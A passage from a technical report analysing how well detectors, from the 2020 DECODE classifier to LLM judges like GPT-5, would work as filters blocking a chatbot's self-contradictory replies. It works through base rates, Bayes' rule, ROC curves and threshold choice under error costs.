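| DeepSeek-V3, claim by claim | 153 | 18 | 89.5% | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, single prompt | 187 | 88 | 68.0% | 71.2 |
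| Qwen3-32B, claim by claim | 194 | 76 | 71.9% | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single prompt | 236 | 219 | 51.9% | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, claim by claim | 78 | 37 | 67.8% | 42.7 |

GPT-5 with a single prompt did best. Its recall was 86.8%, and it wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 consistent replies, a false positive rate of 8%. Given the sample size, the true rate is plausibly between about 5% and 12%.

Llama-3.1-8B had the highest recall in the table, 94.4%, but only because it flagged about 455 of the 500 replies. Its precision was 51.9%, barely above the 50% it would have got by flagging all of them. Recall can't show how good a detector is unless we also know how many consistent replies it flags. F1 doesn't reveal the problem either, because flagging every reply in a balanced test gives an F1 of 66.7. Llama's F1 was 67.0, higher than DeepSeek-V3's 65.0, even though DeepSeek-V3 classified 72% of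 the replies correctly and Llama only 53%.

With a single prompt, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 20, 18 and 20 replies respectively, although GPT-5 caught far more contradictions. Some of these false positives may be labeling errors. Sato and colleagues' judges compared each reply with only one earlier statement, so a reply labeled "consistent" could still contradict something else in the conversation. If so, GPT-5's true false positive rate is slightly below 8%.

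Other features of the data could make the rate too high or too low. The consistent replies are hard to classify, because they were chosen for the high contradiction scores a DECODE detector gave them, but they exclude any reply that even one person thought contradictory. Most of the replies come from older bots, whose contradictions may be cruder than a current model's.

Checking claim by claim improved accuracy for four of the five models, but it is less clear whether it would improve a gate. For GPT-4o, it caught 48 more contradictions and raised F1 from 74.5 to 82.0. It also wrongly flagged 30 more consistent replies, which raised the false positive rate from 7% to 19%. For GPT-5, it added 16 false positives and caught one fewer contradiction. Breaking a reply into several claims gives the model more chances to report a contradiction, whether or not one exists.

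The store of earlier claims helped the weaker models most. Without it, DeepSeek-V3's F1 fell from 72.7 to 50.0, while GPT-5's fell by only one point. A strong model can apparently find the relevant earlier statement in the conversation without the store.

Claim-by-claim checking is also slow. Running it on every turn of one dialogue took between 10 seconds and three minutes, depending on the model. That is acceptable for evaluating a chatbot overnight, but a filter that blocks replies has to run while the user waits.

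GPT-5 looks less reliable in a smaller experiment. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from other conversations, in which bots answered from reference documents, and found only eight contradictions. GPT-5, checking one claim at a time, marked 28 as contradicted and was right about six. The students had labelled most of the other 22 as correct or as lacking evidence. Eight contradictions are too few to measure recall, and in most of them the bot probably contradicted a document rather than itself. GPT-5 wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the 880 claims that were not contradictions, but contradictions were so rare that most of its flags were wrong.

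### Tests of newer models

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and current leading models are probably better at detecting contradictions. Several tests from 2026 are relevant, but none measures how well a model would block inconsistent replies.

The closest test is by Tang and colleagues, who ranked 21 models as judges of conversations. Each judge read two conversations on the same material, one of which had a single planted flaw. It got credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the flawed turn and named the kind of flaw. Self-contradiction was one of the seven kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first and GPT-5.5 second.

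A contradiction filter has a harder task in one respect, because it has no flawless conversation to compare with. When Tang and colleagues had the judges rate conversations one at a time rather than in pairs, the ranking changed noticeably, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.81. A model that is good at choosing between two conversations is therefore not always good at judging a single one.

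The ranking also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote the originals. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote new ones, GPT-5.5 dropped from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order. Similarly, each of Sato and colleagues' two detectors beat the other on the kind of text it was trained on. An operator should therefore test a detector on replies from the generator it will check, and should be careful about using the same model to generate and check replies.

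Better instructions may not fix a weak judge. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for Opus 4.7 four times, adding hints, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning, but no version matched the older Opus 4.6. They recommend changing the judge rather than the prompt. A good judge can be cheap. The open model Gemma 4 31B ranked above several leading commercial models and cost $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

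Small open models seem risky to use as contradiction detectors. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) planted contradictions in chains of logical statements and tested 16 open models. The small ones without special training in reasoning scored zero, and those with 24 to 27 billion parameters did hardly better. They mostly continued the chain as if nothing were wrong. Models trained to reason did better, but none reached 95%. The test used puzzles rather than conversations, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a small model would miss a chatbot's contradiction.

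Long texts can also cause false positives. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o on documents, some of which contained one self-contradictory sentence. The model flagged 78.7% of the contradictory documents and 29.7% of the consistent ones. When judging dialogues with a single prompt, the same model had wrongly flagged only 7%. The tasks differ in more than length, but an operator shouldn't assume that a rate measured on short chats will hold for a bot that writes several paragraphs at a time.

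*SKG-Eval* (2026) addresses the problem of legitimate changes more directly by trying to separate a model's own inconsistencies from updates the user has authorised. If a user changes a booking from Tuesday to Thursday, the bot's next mention of Thursday conflicts with what it said before, but a gate should let it through. The paper's diagnostic test covers this and five other situations with only six conversations, which is enough to show that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

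## Why precision falls in live conversation

About 94% of the DECODE detector's flags were right on the balanced test of bot conversations, but only 24% were right on the full conversations that the test came from. The detector and the threshold were the same, and apparently so were the contradictions. But the full conversations contained far more consistent replies, and the detector wrongly flagged a much larger share of them.

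### The test on full conversations

Nie and colleagues ran the detector on every bot-written line in all 764 of their conversations between people and bots, which totalled 8,933 lines. They counted 381 contradictions. At the default threshold of 0.5, precision was 23.94% and recall was 74.28%.

The reported AUC, or area under the ROC curve, was 87.16 out of 100. If you pick one contradiction and one consistent reply at random, the contradiction has about an 87% chance of getting the higher score. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how common contradictions are, so a filter can have a good AUC even if most of its flags are wrong.

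The counts here are calculated from the percentages in the paper. The detector caught 283 of the 381 contradictions (74.28% recall) and missed 98. Its precision was 23.94%, so it flagged 1,182 replies in total, and 899 of them were false positives. If it had been used to filter replies, it would have blocked more than three consistent replies for every contradiction it stopped.

The number of consistent replies is less certain, because the 8,933 lines include the people's turns. The speakers alternate, so the bots wrote about half of the lines, or roughly 4,470. Nie and colleagues also report that the detector flagged 22.9% of bot lines. If that figure leaves out the marked contradictions, the 899 false positives imply about 4,300 bot replies in all. The table uses the first estimate, and all of its entries except the 381 are calculated from the published figures.

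| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | 283 | 98 | 381 |
| Consistent replies | 899 | about 3,190 | about 4,090 |
| Total | 1,182 | about 3,280 | about 4,470 |

The base rate was therefore about 8.5%, and the false positive rate about 22%. Mistakenly counting the human's lines as well as the bot's would roughly halve both. Nie and colleagues note that always answering "no contradiction" would be right 95.73% of the time, which implies a base rate of 4.3%. That figure comes from dividing 381 contradictions by all 8,933 lines, but a gate checks only the bot's lines. The 8.5% figure also fits another result in the paper, in which people identified roughly 4% to 12% of lines as contradictions, depending on the type of bot.

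None of the other versions did better. Nie and colleagues ran eight detectors on these conversations. The detectors differed in design and training data, and the lowest precision was 15.63%. The whole-history detector trained on DECODE flagged about 1,120 replies, almost as many as the best one, but caught only 191 contradictions.

A precision of 24% is still much better than chance. Blocking 1,182 replies at random would catch about 100 contradictions, and this gate caught 283. The detector is also useful for comparing bots. Its average score for each type of bot correlated at 0.81 with the contradiction rate that people found, because errors on single replies matter less in an average over hundreds of them than they do in a gate, which has to decide about one reply at a time.

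### How precision depends on the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the precision of any detector from three numbers. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Then

precision = *b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The first term, *b* × *r*, is the share of all replies that are contradictions and get flagged. The other term in the denominator is the share that are consistent but get flagged. With DECODE's figures, 1,000 draft replies would include 85 contradictions and 915 consistent replies. The detector would flag 63 of the contradictions and about 201 of the consistent replies, so its precision would be 63/264, or 24%.

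The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged reply is a contradiction are

*b* / (1 − *b*) × *r* / *f*

The first fraction describes the chatbot and its conversations, and the second describes how well the detector separates contradictions from other replies. In the full conversations, *r*/*f* was about 3.4, so a flag multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about 3.4. The odds were about 1 to 10.7 before the flag and about 1 to 3.2 after it.

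On a balanced test the odds start at 1 to 1, so any detector whose recall *r* is greater than its false positive rate *f* has a precision above 50%. Precision on a balanced test is therefore very weak evidence of how a gate will perform in live use. To reach 50% precision there, a detector needs a recall almost 11 times its false positive rate at a base rate of 8.5%, and 99 times at a base rate of 1%.

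### The false positive rate also rose

The low base rate explains only part of the fall in precision from 94% to 24%. On the balanced test, the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the consistent replies, or about 18 of 382. At that rate, the detector would have produced about 200 false positives in the full conversations instead of 899, and precision would have been about 59%.

Precision falls for two reasons. The share of contradictions drops from half to 8.5%, which lowers precision from 94% to 59%, and the false positive rate rises, which lowers it further to 24%. An operator who applied Bayes' rule with the exact base rate but the balanced test's error rates would therefore have predicted 59% precision instead of 24%.

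Nie and colleagues don't explain why the rate rose, but there are a few possible explanations. Three annotators had checked each label in the balanced test, which probably kept doubtful replies out. In the full conversations, disputed replies apparently counted as consistent, and the detector flagged nearly half of them. This can't account for the whole increase, because over 1,700 of the roughly 4,090 consistent replies would have to be disputed to produce 700 extra false positives at that rate.

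Who wrote the lines may also matter. The detector flagged only 5.5% of the lines that people wrote in these conversations, compared with 22.9% of bot lines. Half of the balanced test's dialogues end with a contradicting line by a bot, but the paper doesn't say who speaks last in the other half. If many of those end with a person's line, a false positive rate near 5% is what we would expect. If this guess is right, the balanced test never measured how often the detector flags a bot's consistent replies.

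A third possible cause is conversation length, because longer conversations give the pairwise detector more chances to make a false match. If the balanced test used shorter excerpts, it would have had fewer false positives.

The false positive rate therefore depends on who writes the replies and how long the conversations are, and both change when an operator moves the detector to a new chatbot. A generator that writes more like a person may trigger fewer false positives than the bots of 2020 did.

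### What the gate would do to a conversation

The gate would have blocked about 26% of everything the bots wrote. It would also have made the conversations more consistent. The residual rate is

*b* × (1 − *r*) / (*b* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*))

which here is 98 missed contradictions among about 3,280 replies that pass, or 3%, down from 8.5%. This covers only the original drafts that get through. Whatever the system sends in place of the 1,182 blocked ones could contain contradictions of its own.

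The gate would reduce contradictions from one for every two conversations to one for every eight, but it would also block an average of 1.2 good replies per conversation.

The average conversation had about six bot replies. If all six are consistent and the detector errs independently on each of them, the chance that it wrongly blocks at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.22)⁶ ≈ 77%

A user whose bot never contradicts itself would thus probably still run into the filter.

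The detector's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If it tends to misread something the bot said early on, it may wrongly flag several later replies as contradicting that statement. The false positives would then cluster in some conversations, which would lower the 77%. But the bot's first reply has nothing to contradict, so all the false positives must fall on later ones. Adjusting for this puts the false positive rate for later replies at about 27%, and the chance of at least one wrong block in five of them at about 79%.

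These figures come from recorded conversations in which nothing was blocked, but a working filter would change the rest of the conversation. Suppose a bot says it is a stay-at-home mom and then says it has no kids. In a recording, both lines stay in the history, and almost anything the bot later says about children conflicts with one of them. A filter that blocked the second line would prevent those conflicts, but if it missed that line, it would go on to block good replies that contradict it. A test on recorded conversations can't show which effect is larger.

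*BOTSTALK* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that generated training conversations automatically and checked each reply for contradictions as the bots wrote. Three agents, specialised in personality, knowledge and empathy, proposed replies, and an inference model rejected any that contradicted the descriptions assigned to the speakers. After a rejection, the agent tried again until a reply passed. The model classed about half of all replies as contradictions.

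Many of these rejections may have been right. Each agent could see only its own description, and about 70% of the rejected replies conflicted with a description that belonged to another agent. In the paper's example, the speaker's persona includes wearing sneakers every day, and the rejected reply is a complaint that their sandals tore yesterday. The check compared replies with assigned descriptions rather than with the bot's earlier turns, so it isn't a direct test of the filter proposed in 2021. Still, the inference model rejected half of the replies despite an accuracy of 90.59% on its own benchmark, which shows that a benchmark score is a poor guide to how many replies an operator should expect a filter to block.

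### The argument for strict blocking

The only support that Nie and colleagues give for "strict blocking" is that recall and AUC are acceptable. To get from there to blocking replies, the argument needs three premises:

1. The filter catches most contradictions.
2. A contradiction costs much more than the loss of a good reply.
3. The system can replace a blocked reply with a better one.

If all three premises are true, low precision may not matter much. The filter blocks 3.2 good replies for each contradiction it stops, which is worthwhile if a contradiction is, say, ten times as bad as a lost reply. The third premise reduces the harm of blocking a good reply, because a user who gets an equally good one instead has lost nothing. If the second premise is true but the first is false, the user loses good replies and still sees most of the contradictions.

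The 2021 test of the filter provides direct evidence only about the first premise. Given the published recall of 74.28%, that premise is true of this detector, but it could also be true of a detector with very low precision.

However, that recall seems to cover only the contradictions that all three readers agreed on. The detector flagged 46.3% of the lines that two of the three readers found contradictory, barely more than the 44.3% it flagged when only one did. Yet a line that two out of three readers find contradictory will probably bother many users.

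The effect depends on how many lines had exactly two votes for a contradiction. In Nie and colleagues' separate experiment with BlenderBot's ordinary replies, as many replies had two votes as had three. If the same were true here, there would be another 381 lines with two votes, and the detector would have flagged about 176 of them. Counting a majority vote as a contradiction would then lower recall from 74% to about 60% and raise precision from 24% to about 39%. Both ways of counting are valid, but a defender of the filter can't combine the recall from one with the precision from the other.

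The detector catches most of the clear contradictions in this data and somewhat less than half of the disputed ones. The first premise holds here, but by a smaller margin than the headline figure suggests.

### The same detector on other conversations

In a second test, Finch and colleagues (2023) ran the released DECODE detector on bots and conversations that DECODE's creators did not collect. They used 1,634 ABC-Eval replies that two people had labelled. The replies came from conversations with university students, which averaged about 15 bot replies each. The detector flagged 215 replies, while the annotators marked an average of about 101 each.

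| | DECODE's conversations | ABC-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Bot replies | about 4,470 | 1,634 |
| Base rate | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Contradictions caught | 283 of 381 | about 49 of 101 |
| Good replies flagged | 899 | about 166 |
| Recall | 74.3% | 49.1% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 10.8% |
| Precision | 23.9% | 22.8% |
| Residual rate | 3.0% | 3.7% |

Precision is almost the same in the two tests, but the detector's errors differ. It flagged replies much less readily in the ABC-Eval conversations, where it wrongly flagged half the share of good replies that it did in the other test but missed half of the contradictions. As a filter, it would have blocked 13% of all replies and reduced the contradiction rate only from 6.2% to 3.7%.

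On this evidence the first premise is false, since 49.1% is less than half. But the figure may understate the detector's performance, partly because one of the four bots in ABC-Eval was a version of BlenderBot that already used DECODE to pick the least contradictory of several candidate replies. The contradictions left in its conversations were mostly ones the detector had already missed, so it was unlikely to catch many of them on a second look.

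Each label also comes from a single annotator rather than a unanimous panel, and each annotator marked only about 44% of the contradictions the other marked. The DECODE detector found at least as large a share of one annotator's contradictions as the other annotator did, but it flagged twice as many replies to do so. Some of the labeled contradictions it missed were surely replies that most people would accept.

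Finch and colleagues also tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT on the task. It flagged 250 replies, with a precision of 14.6% and a recall of 35.9%, both lower than DECODE's. General models have improved greatly since then.

The two tests suggest that the 2021 detector's recall is between a half and three quarters, depending on the bots and on who decides what a contradiction is. That is enough to remove many contradictions, but it only weakly supports the word "strict", which implies that few get through.

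### A better detector and rarer contradictions

With a stronger detector the first premise looks much safer. In the balanced test in *VISTA*, GPT-5 with a single prompt had a recall of 86.8% and a false positive rate of 8%. Its ratio of recall to false positive rate is almost 11, against 3.4 for DECODE in live use. Bayes' rule shows what happens to its precision as contradictions become rarer:

| Base rate | Caught per 1,000 replies | Good replies blocked per 1,000 | Precision |
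|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 434 | 40 | 92% |
| 8.5% | 74 | 73 | 50% |
| 5% | 43 | 76 | 36% |
| 1% | 9 | 79 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 80 | 1% |

For the bots that Nie and colleagues studied, half of the replies GPT-5 blocked would be contradictions, which is about twice DECODE's precision. The residual contradiction rate would be 1.3%. In a conversation with six consistent replies, GPT-5 would have about a 39% chance of blocking at least one of them, if its errors are independent.

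If 1% of the chatbot's replies are contradictions, nine out of ten blocked replies would be consistent. As the chatbot improves, the number of contradictions the filter can stop falls in proportion to their base rate, but the number of consistent replies it blocks hardly changes, because nearly all replies were consistent to begin with. A more consistent chatbot therefore makes the filter harder to justify, even though the filter works as well as before.

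The table assumes that GPT-5 would have the same error rates in live use as on the balanced test, but DECODE's changed. The balanced test is also small, so its estimate of the false positive rate is uncertain. If the true rate is between 5% and 12%, precision is between 40% and 62% at a base rate of 8.5%. At a base rate of 1%, it is between 7% and 15%, so most blocks would be wrong even at the lowest false positive rate in that range.

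*VISTA*'s smaller experiment, with a base rate of 0.9%, shows the effect in real data. GPT-5's false positive rate there was less than a third of its rate on the balanced test, but only 6 of its 28 flags were correct.

If 1% of replies are contradictions, a detector with GPT-5's recall would need a false positive rate below 0.9%, or about one consistent reply in 114, for half of its blocks to be correct. The best current models may be able to do this, but no published test seems to show it, and a test with 250 consistent replies is too small to tell.

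### How often current chatbots contradict themselves

The case for using a filter today depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of replies that are contradictions. There doesn't seem to be a published figure for chatbots from 2025 or 2026, and the closest studies measure something else.

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) examined the largest number of conversations. Language models played the users in about 36,000 dialogues with eight open chatbots, in six languages, and GPT-4.1 labelled the faults. The label "incoherent" covers chatbots that contradict themselves, but also those that say things that don't follow from what came before. Because each label applies to a whole dialogue, estimating the rate of contradictions per reply would mean somehow removing the non sequiturs, then dividing by at least the four or five chatbot replies in a typical dialogue. For example,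 if 5% of these dialogues contained one contradiction each, the base rate would be about 1% of replies.

Using this study to estimate a base rate has other problems. Mendonça and colleagues say that the eight chatbots, which include versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, don't represent the state of the art, and that model judges probably overestimate how common faults are. When GPT-4.1 judged the same dialogues five times, it was least consistent on the incoherence label. In German, many of the coherence problems came from Qwen models mixing Chinese or English words into their replies, not from contradictions.

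The simulated users could bias the rate in the other direction. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared the turns of real chatbot users with turns that GPT-4.1 wrote in their place. Real users contradicted themselves, misunderstood things and kept disagreeing at moderate rates, while GPT-4.1 almost never did. Staying consistent is easier for a chatbot when it talks to simulated users like these than when it talks to people.

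The same result is weak evidence that newer models seldom contradict themselves unprompted. GPT-4.1 produced almost no logical contradictions when it wrote the user's side of long conversations. But users mostly ask for things, so it made fewer claims that it could later contradict than a chatbot would when answering.

*A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) draws on WildChat, a collection of 4.8 million real conversations between people and chatbots. The paper's list of ways a conversation can fail includes the AI saying one thing and later the opposite without admitting the change. This is close to the kind of contradiction that a gate for factual answers should block, and counting such cases in a random sample of WildChat would give a much better estimate of the base rate than anything above.

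Chatbots reverse themselves far more often in tests that put pressure on them. In the clinical test by Guo and colleagues, spreading the answer options over several turns cut the accuracy of 17 models, and their success at declining wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average and by as much as 65% for some models. Larger models did better in some respects but were more likely to adopt a wrong suggestion after first declining to choose. These figures can't supply a base rate for ordinary conversation, because most users don't offer a chatbot one wrong answer after another. The self-coherence part of *MultiChallenge*, by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, can't supply one either, because the researchers chose its conversations for being hard.

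For a leading model in ordinary conversation, a contradiction rate of 1% or less seems plausible. In the 2026 test of whether models keep to earlier commitments, GPT-5.4 failed in 5.6% of scenarios, and those were long dialogues written to make it fail. The 1% figure is still a guess, and the rate surely varies a lot between uses. In a service where users often argue with the bot, perhaps 20% of replies could be reversals. A filter with GPT-5's error rates would then have a precision of about 73% and could be reasonable to use, but at a base rate of 1% its precision would be 10% and it could be nearly useless.

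Before blocking anything, an operator can measure the base rate of contradictions by having people read a random sample of the chatbot's replies, along with the conversations they came from. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 1,500 replies would contain about 15 contradictions, enough to place the rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.6%. Reading only the replies the detector flags would be quicker and would give the precision directly, but it would reveal nothing about the contradictions the detector misses.

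## How the decision threshold moves the trade-off

A lower threshold catches more contradictions but also blocks more good replies. Nie and colleagues published live results only for their default of 0.5, so an operator considering another setting has to estimate the trade-off.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

An ROC curve shows every combination of recall and false positive rate that a detector can reach. The curve starts with the threshold above the highest score, where the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, recall rises and the curve goes up at the score of each contradiction, while the false positive rate rises and the curve goes right at the score of each consistent reply. A detector that scores at random produces a diagonal line. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.5 for that detector and 1 for a perfect one.

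A precision-recall curve uses the same thresholds as a ROC curve but plots precision against recall. Each point on one curve matches exactly one point on the other, but the precision-recall curve also depends on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a detector scoring at random produces a flat line at the base rate.

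McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a formula that shows how a filter can have a good AUC but poor precision. AUC equals 1 minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at each contradiction's score in turn.

DECODE's live AUC was 87.16%, so on average 12.84% of consistent replies scored higher than a given contradiction. In 1,000 drafts, about 915 replies are consistent and 85 are contradictions. An average of about 117 consistent replies would therefore score higher than a given contradiction, which is more than the total number of contradictions.

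Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when one class is rare. McDermott and colleagues reject this as a general rule and argue that the choice should depend on which errors matter. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) counts every mistake in which a consistent reply scores just above a contradiction equally, whereas the precision-recall area gives more weight to such mistakes among the highest scores. The precision-recall area therefore suits a gate that blocks only the clearest cases, but a strict gate also has to get the lower scores right. Precision-recall curves are also imprecise when there are few positive cases, according to *Resolving power* (2023). An operator who has already chosen a threshold needs only the error rates at that threshold.

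OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* reports results for a guardrail that checks statements against reference documents. The test used 300 statements, half of them false or unsupported. With GPT-5 mini, AUC was 0.934 and precision was 81.3% at 90% recall. Recall was therefore about 4.3 times the false positive rate. If the same ratio held, precision would be 29% at a base rate of 8.5% and 4% at a base rate of 1%.

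### The rest of DECODE's curve

A simple model can estimate the filter's results at thresholds that Nie and colleagues didn't report. It assumes that the scores for consistent replies and for contradictions each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the mean for contradictions is *d* standard deviations higher. The real scores lie between 0 and 1 and surely aren't normally distributed, but an ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank the replies. The model can therefore still be used if some rescaling that preserves this ranking makes the two distributions roughly normal with equal spread.

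If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*, then

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

An AUC of 0.87 gives a separation *d* of about 1.6. The recall at any false positive rate *f* is then

recall = Φ(*d* + Φ⁻¹(*f*))

These are the results at a base rate of 8.5%, with the published point in the last row for comparison:

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision | Share of drafts blocked | Residual rate |
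|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 69% | 3% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 48% | 47% | 9% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 63% | 37% | 14% | 3.7% |
| 22% | 80% | 25% | 27% | 2.4% |
| 37% | 90% | 18% | 42% | 1.5% |
| 52% | 95% | 15% | 55% | 1.0% |
| 22% (published) | 74% | 24% | 26% | 3.0% |

At a false positive rate of 22%, the detector's published recall is 74%, slightly below the 80% that the model predicts. The real curve has the same AUC as the model's, so it must be slightly higher at some other false positive rates. The other rows are therefore approximations and could be several points too high or too low.

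None of the thresholds in the table looks attractive. At a false positive rate of 1%, most of the blocked replies are real contradictions, but the gate catches less than a quarter of all contradictions and users hardly notice a difference. To catch 95% of them, which is closer to "strict blocking", the gate has to block more than half of the bot's replies.

A better detector catches more contradictions at the same false positive rate. In the *VISTA* test, GPT-5 had 86.8% recall at a false positive rate of 8%, where DECODE's curve gives about 58%. In the same normal model, GPT-5's result corresponds to a separation of about 2.5. Raising its recall to 95% would mean wrongly blocking about 19% of consistent replies, and precision at a base rate of 8.5% would be about 32%. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from a single point on a balanced test, but it suggests that even a strong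 detector would have to block many consistent replies to catch the last few contradictions.

### What the threshold implies about costs

Which row is best depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is a contradiction, C_false the cost of blocking a consistent reply and C_miss the cost of letting a contradiction through. Blocking the draft has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and sending it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

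*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a rule that, in this case, sets the threshold by how bad it is to block a consistent reply compared with missing a contradiction. If the two errors are equally bad, the system should block drafts that are more likely than not to be contradictions. If a miss is ten times as bad, it should block any draft with a probability of contradiction above 1/11, or about 9%.

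Blocking a reply that is probably fine can be rational, just as a bank in one of Elkan's examples refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

The DECODE gate blocks about 3.2 consistent replies for every contradiction it stops, so using it is better than having no gate only if letting a contradiction through is more than 3.2 times as harmful as blocking a consistent reply. This assumes that replacing a blocked reply has no drawbacks of its own and that the replacement never contradicts anything.

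The quality of the replacement affects both costs. Elkan warns that people often measure the costs in such problems from different baselines and get incoherent results. A sensible baseline here is whatever the user receives when the gate fires. C_false is then how much better a good draft is than the replacement, and C_miss is how much worse a contradiction is than the replacement. A poor replacement raises C_false and lowers C_miss, and both changes make the gate less worthwhile.

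We can use the ratio of 3.2 to judge whether this gate is better than no gate, but not whether 0.5 is the right threshold, because precision is an average over all flagged replies. Replies with scores near 1 are more likely than average to be contradictions, and those just above 0.5 are less likely. The operator could let these borderline replies through and still block the rest, so blocking them has to be worthwhile by itself.

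The normal model gives an estimate of both break-even ratios, again at a base rate of 8.5%:

| False positive rate | Break-even C_miss / C_false, average flagged reply | Break-even C_miss / C_false, reply at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 22% | 3.0 | 11 |
| 37% | 4.5 | 23 |
| 52% | 5.9 | 42 |

Suppose a miss does five times as much harm as a false positive, and count each false positive as one unit of harm. Without a gate, 85 contradictions get through in 1,000 drafts, for a total of 425 units. The modeled total falls to about 290 at a false positive rate of 22%, which is close to DECODE's default setting, and to about 250 at 10%. In this case the default gate is better than no gate, but one that blocks fewer drafts is better still.

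If the ratio is between about 3 and 11, the operator should use a higher threshold than DECODE's default. A filter that catches 95% of contradictions is the best choice only if a miss does about 42 times as much harm as a false positive. That may be true for a bot that gives medical advice, but it's unlikely for one that chats about hobbies.

### Scores that aren't probabilities

The cost rule requires a probability, and a detector's score may not be one. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the replies that score 0.7 are contradictions. DECODE's scores in live conversation were not calibrated. Its precision was 24%, but with calibrated scores it would have been above 50%, because every flagged reply would have had at least an even chance of being a contradiction. Across the bot types in the study, the detector's average score ranged from roughly 0.15 to 0.5, while people found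 contradictions in roughly 4% to 12% of lines.

One cause is that half of the detector's training dialogues were contradictory. Elkan derives a correction for a classifier trained at one base rate and used at another. It is simplest with odds. For a detector trained on balanced data and used at base rate *b*,

corrected odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *b* / (1 − *b*)

where *s* is the score. At a base rate of 8.5%, a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 8.5%. The invented score of 0.93 for the draft about having no kids becomes 55%, and a draft needs a score of about 0.915 to be more likely than not a contradiction.

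With this correction, a threshold of 0.5 is right if a miss is about 11 times as bad as a false positive. The normal model gave the same figure for DECODE's false positive rate, although it used the AUC rather than the scores. Both methods are rough, but their agreement makes the figure somewhat more credible.

Even at a fixed threshold, the implied ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false positive also changes with the base rate of contradictions. At a base rate of 1%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 1% probability of contradiction, and blocking at that score makes sense only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false positive. If the chatbot improves and contradictions become rarer, an operator who keeps the default threshold is in effect treating each missed contradiction as more harmful relative to a false positive.

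Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. That wasn't true of DECODE, whose false positive rate also rose in live conversation. It is safer to have people label a sample of the chatbot's own replies, then group the replies by score and count the contradictions in each group. Elkan similarly recommends finding the right threshold by experiment when a classifier ranks cases well but gives unreliable probabilities.

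This kind of recalibration lets the operator interpret a score, but it does not change how the replies are ranked, so it adds no new operating points for the detector.

### Longer conversations

Because the best DECODE detector keeps the highest score over all the bot's earlier lines, a fixed threshold also becomes stricter as a conversation grows. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of consistent pairs and its errors are independent, the false positive rate for a reply with *m* earlier lines is

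1 − 0.95^*m*

The gate would block 5% of a perfectly consistent bot's replies when there is one earlier line to check against and 23% when there are five. By the sixteenth reply, with fifteen earlier lines, it would block 54%.

The errors are probably far from independent, because every pair contains the same draft. A draft that sounds like a rebuttal may score high against several earlier lines, and a bland one may score low against all of them. If the errors coincided completely, the rate would stay at 5% regardless of the conversation's length.

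The two live tests don't show a simple effect of length either. The ABC-Eval conversations averaged about 15 bot replies and DECODE's about six, yet the false positive rate was 10.8% in the longer conversations and 22% in the shorter ones. If errors were independent, those rates would mean the detector misjudged about 10% of pairs in DECODE's conversations and under 2% in ABC-Eval's. The bots and the labelling also differed, so this doesn't rule out a length effect, but length clearly isn't the main reason the rates differ. Comparing early and late replies within the same conversations would settle whether length has an effect, but neither study reports that comparison.

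An operator who finds that longer conversations produce more false positives can raise the threshold as the conversation grows. To keep the false positive rate for the whole reply at 5%, the detector can wrongly flag only about 1% of pairs when there are five earlier lines, and about 0.3% when there are fifteen. These limits again assume that errors on different pairs are independent, so they are stricter than necessary if errors tend to occur together.

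This lowers recall. If the detector separates contradictory pairs from consistent ones with the same *d* of 1.6, the chance that it flags the pair containing the real contradiction would fall from 48% with one earlier line to 24% with five and about 14% with fifteen. The gate would then be weakest late in a long conversation, when the user has had the most time to rely on what the bot said. Comparing the draft only with earlier lines on the same subject would avoid some of this loss, if the system can find those lines reliably.

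### More than one threshold

The cost rule also implies that the threshold should depend on the reply's subject. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of its value, while approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

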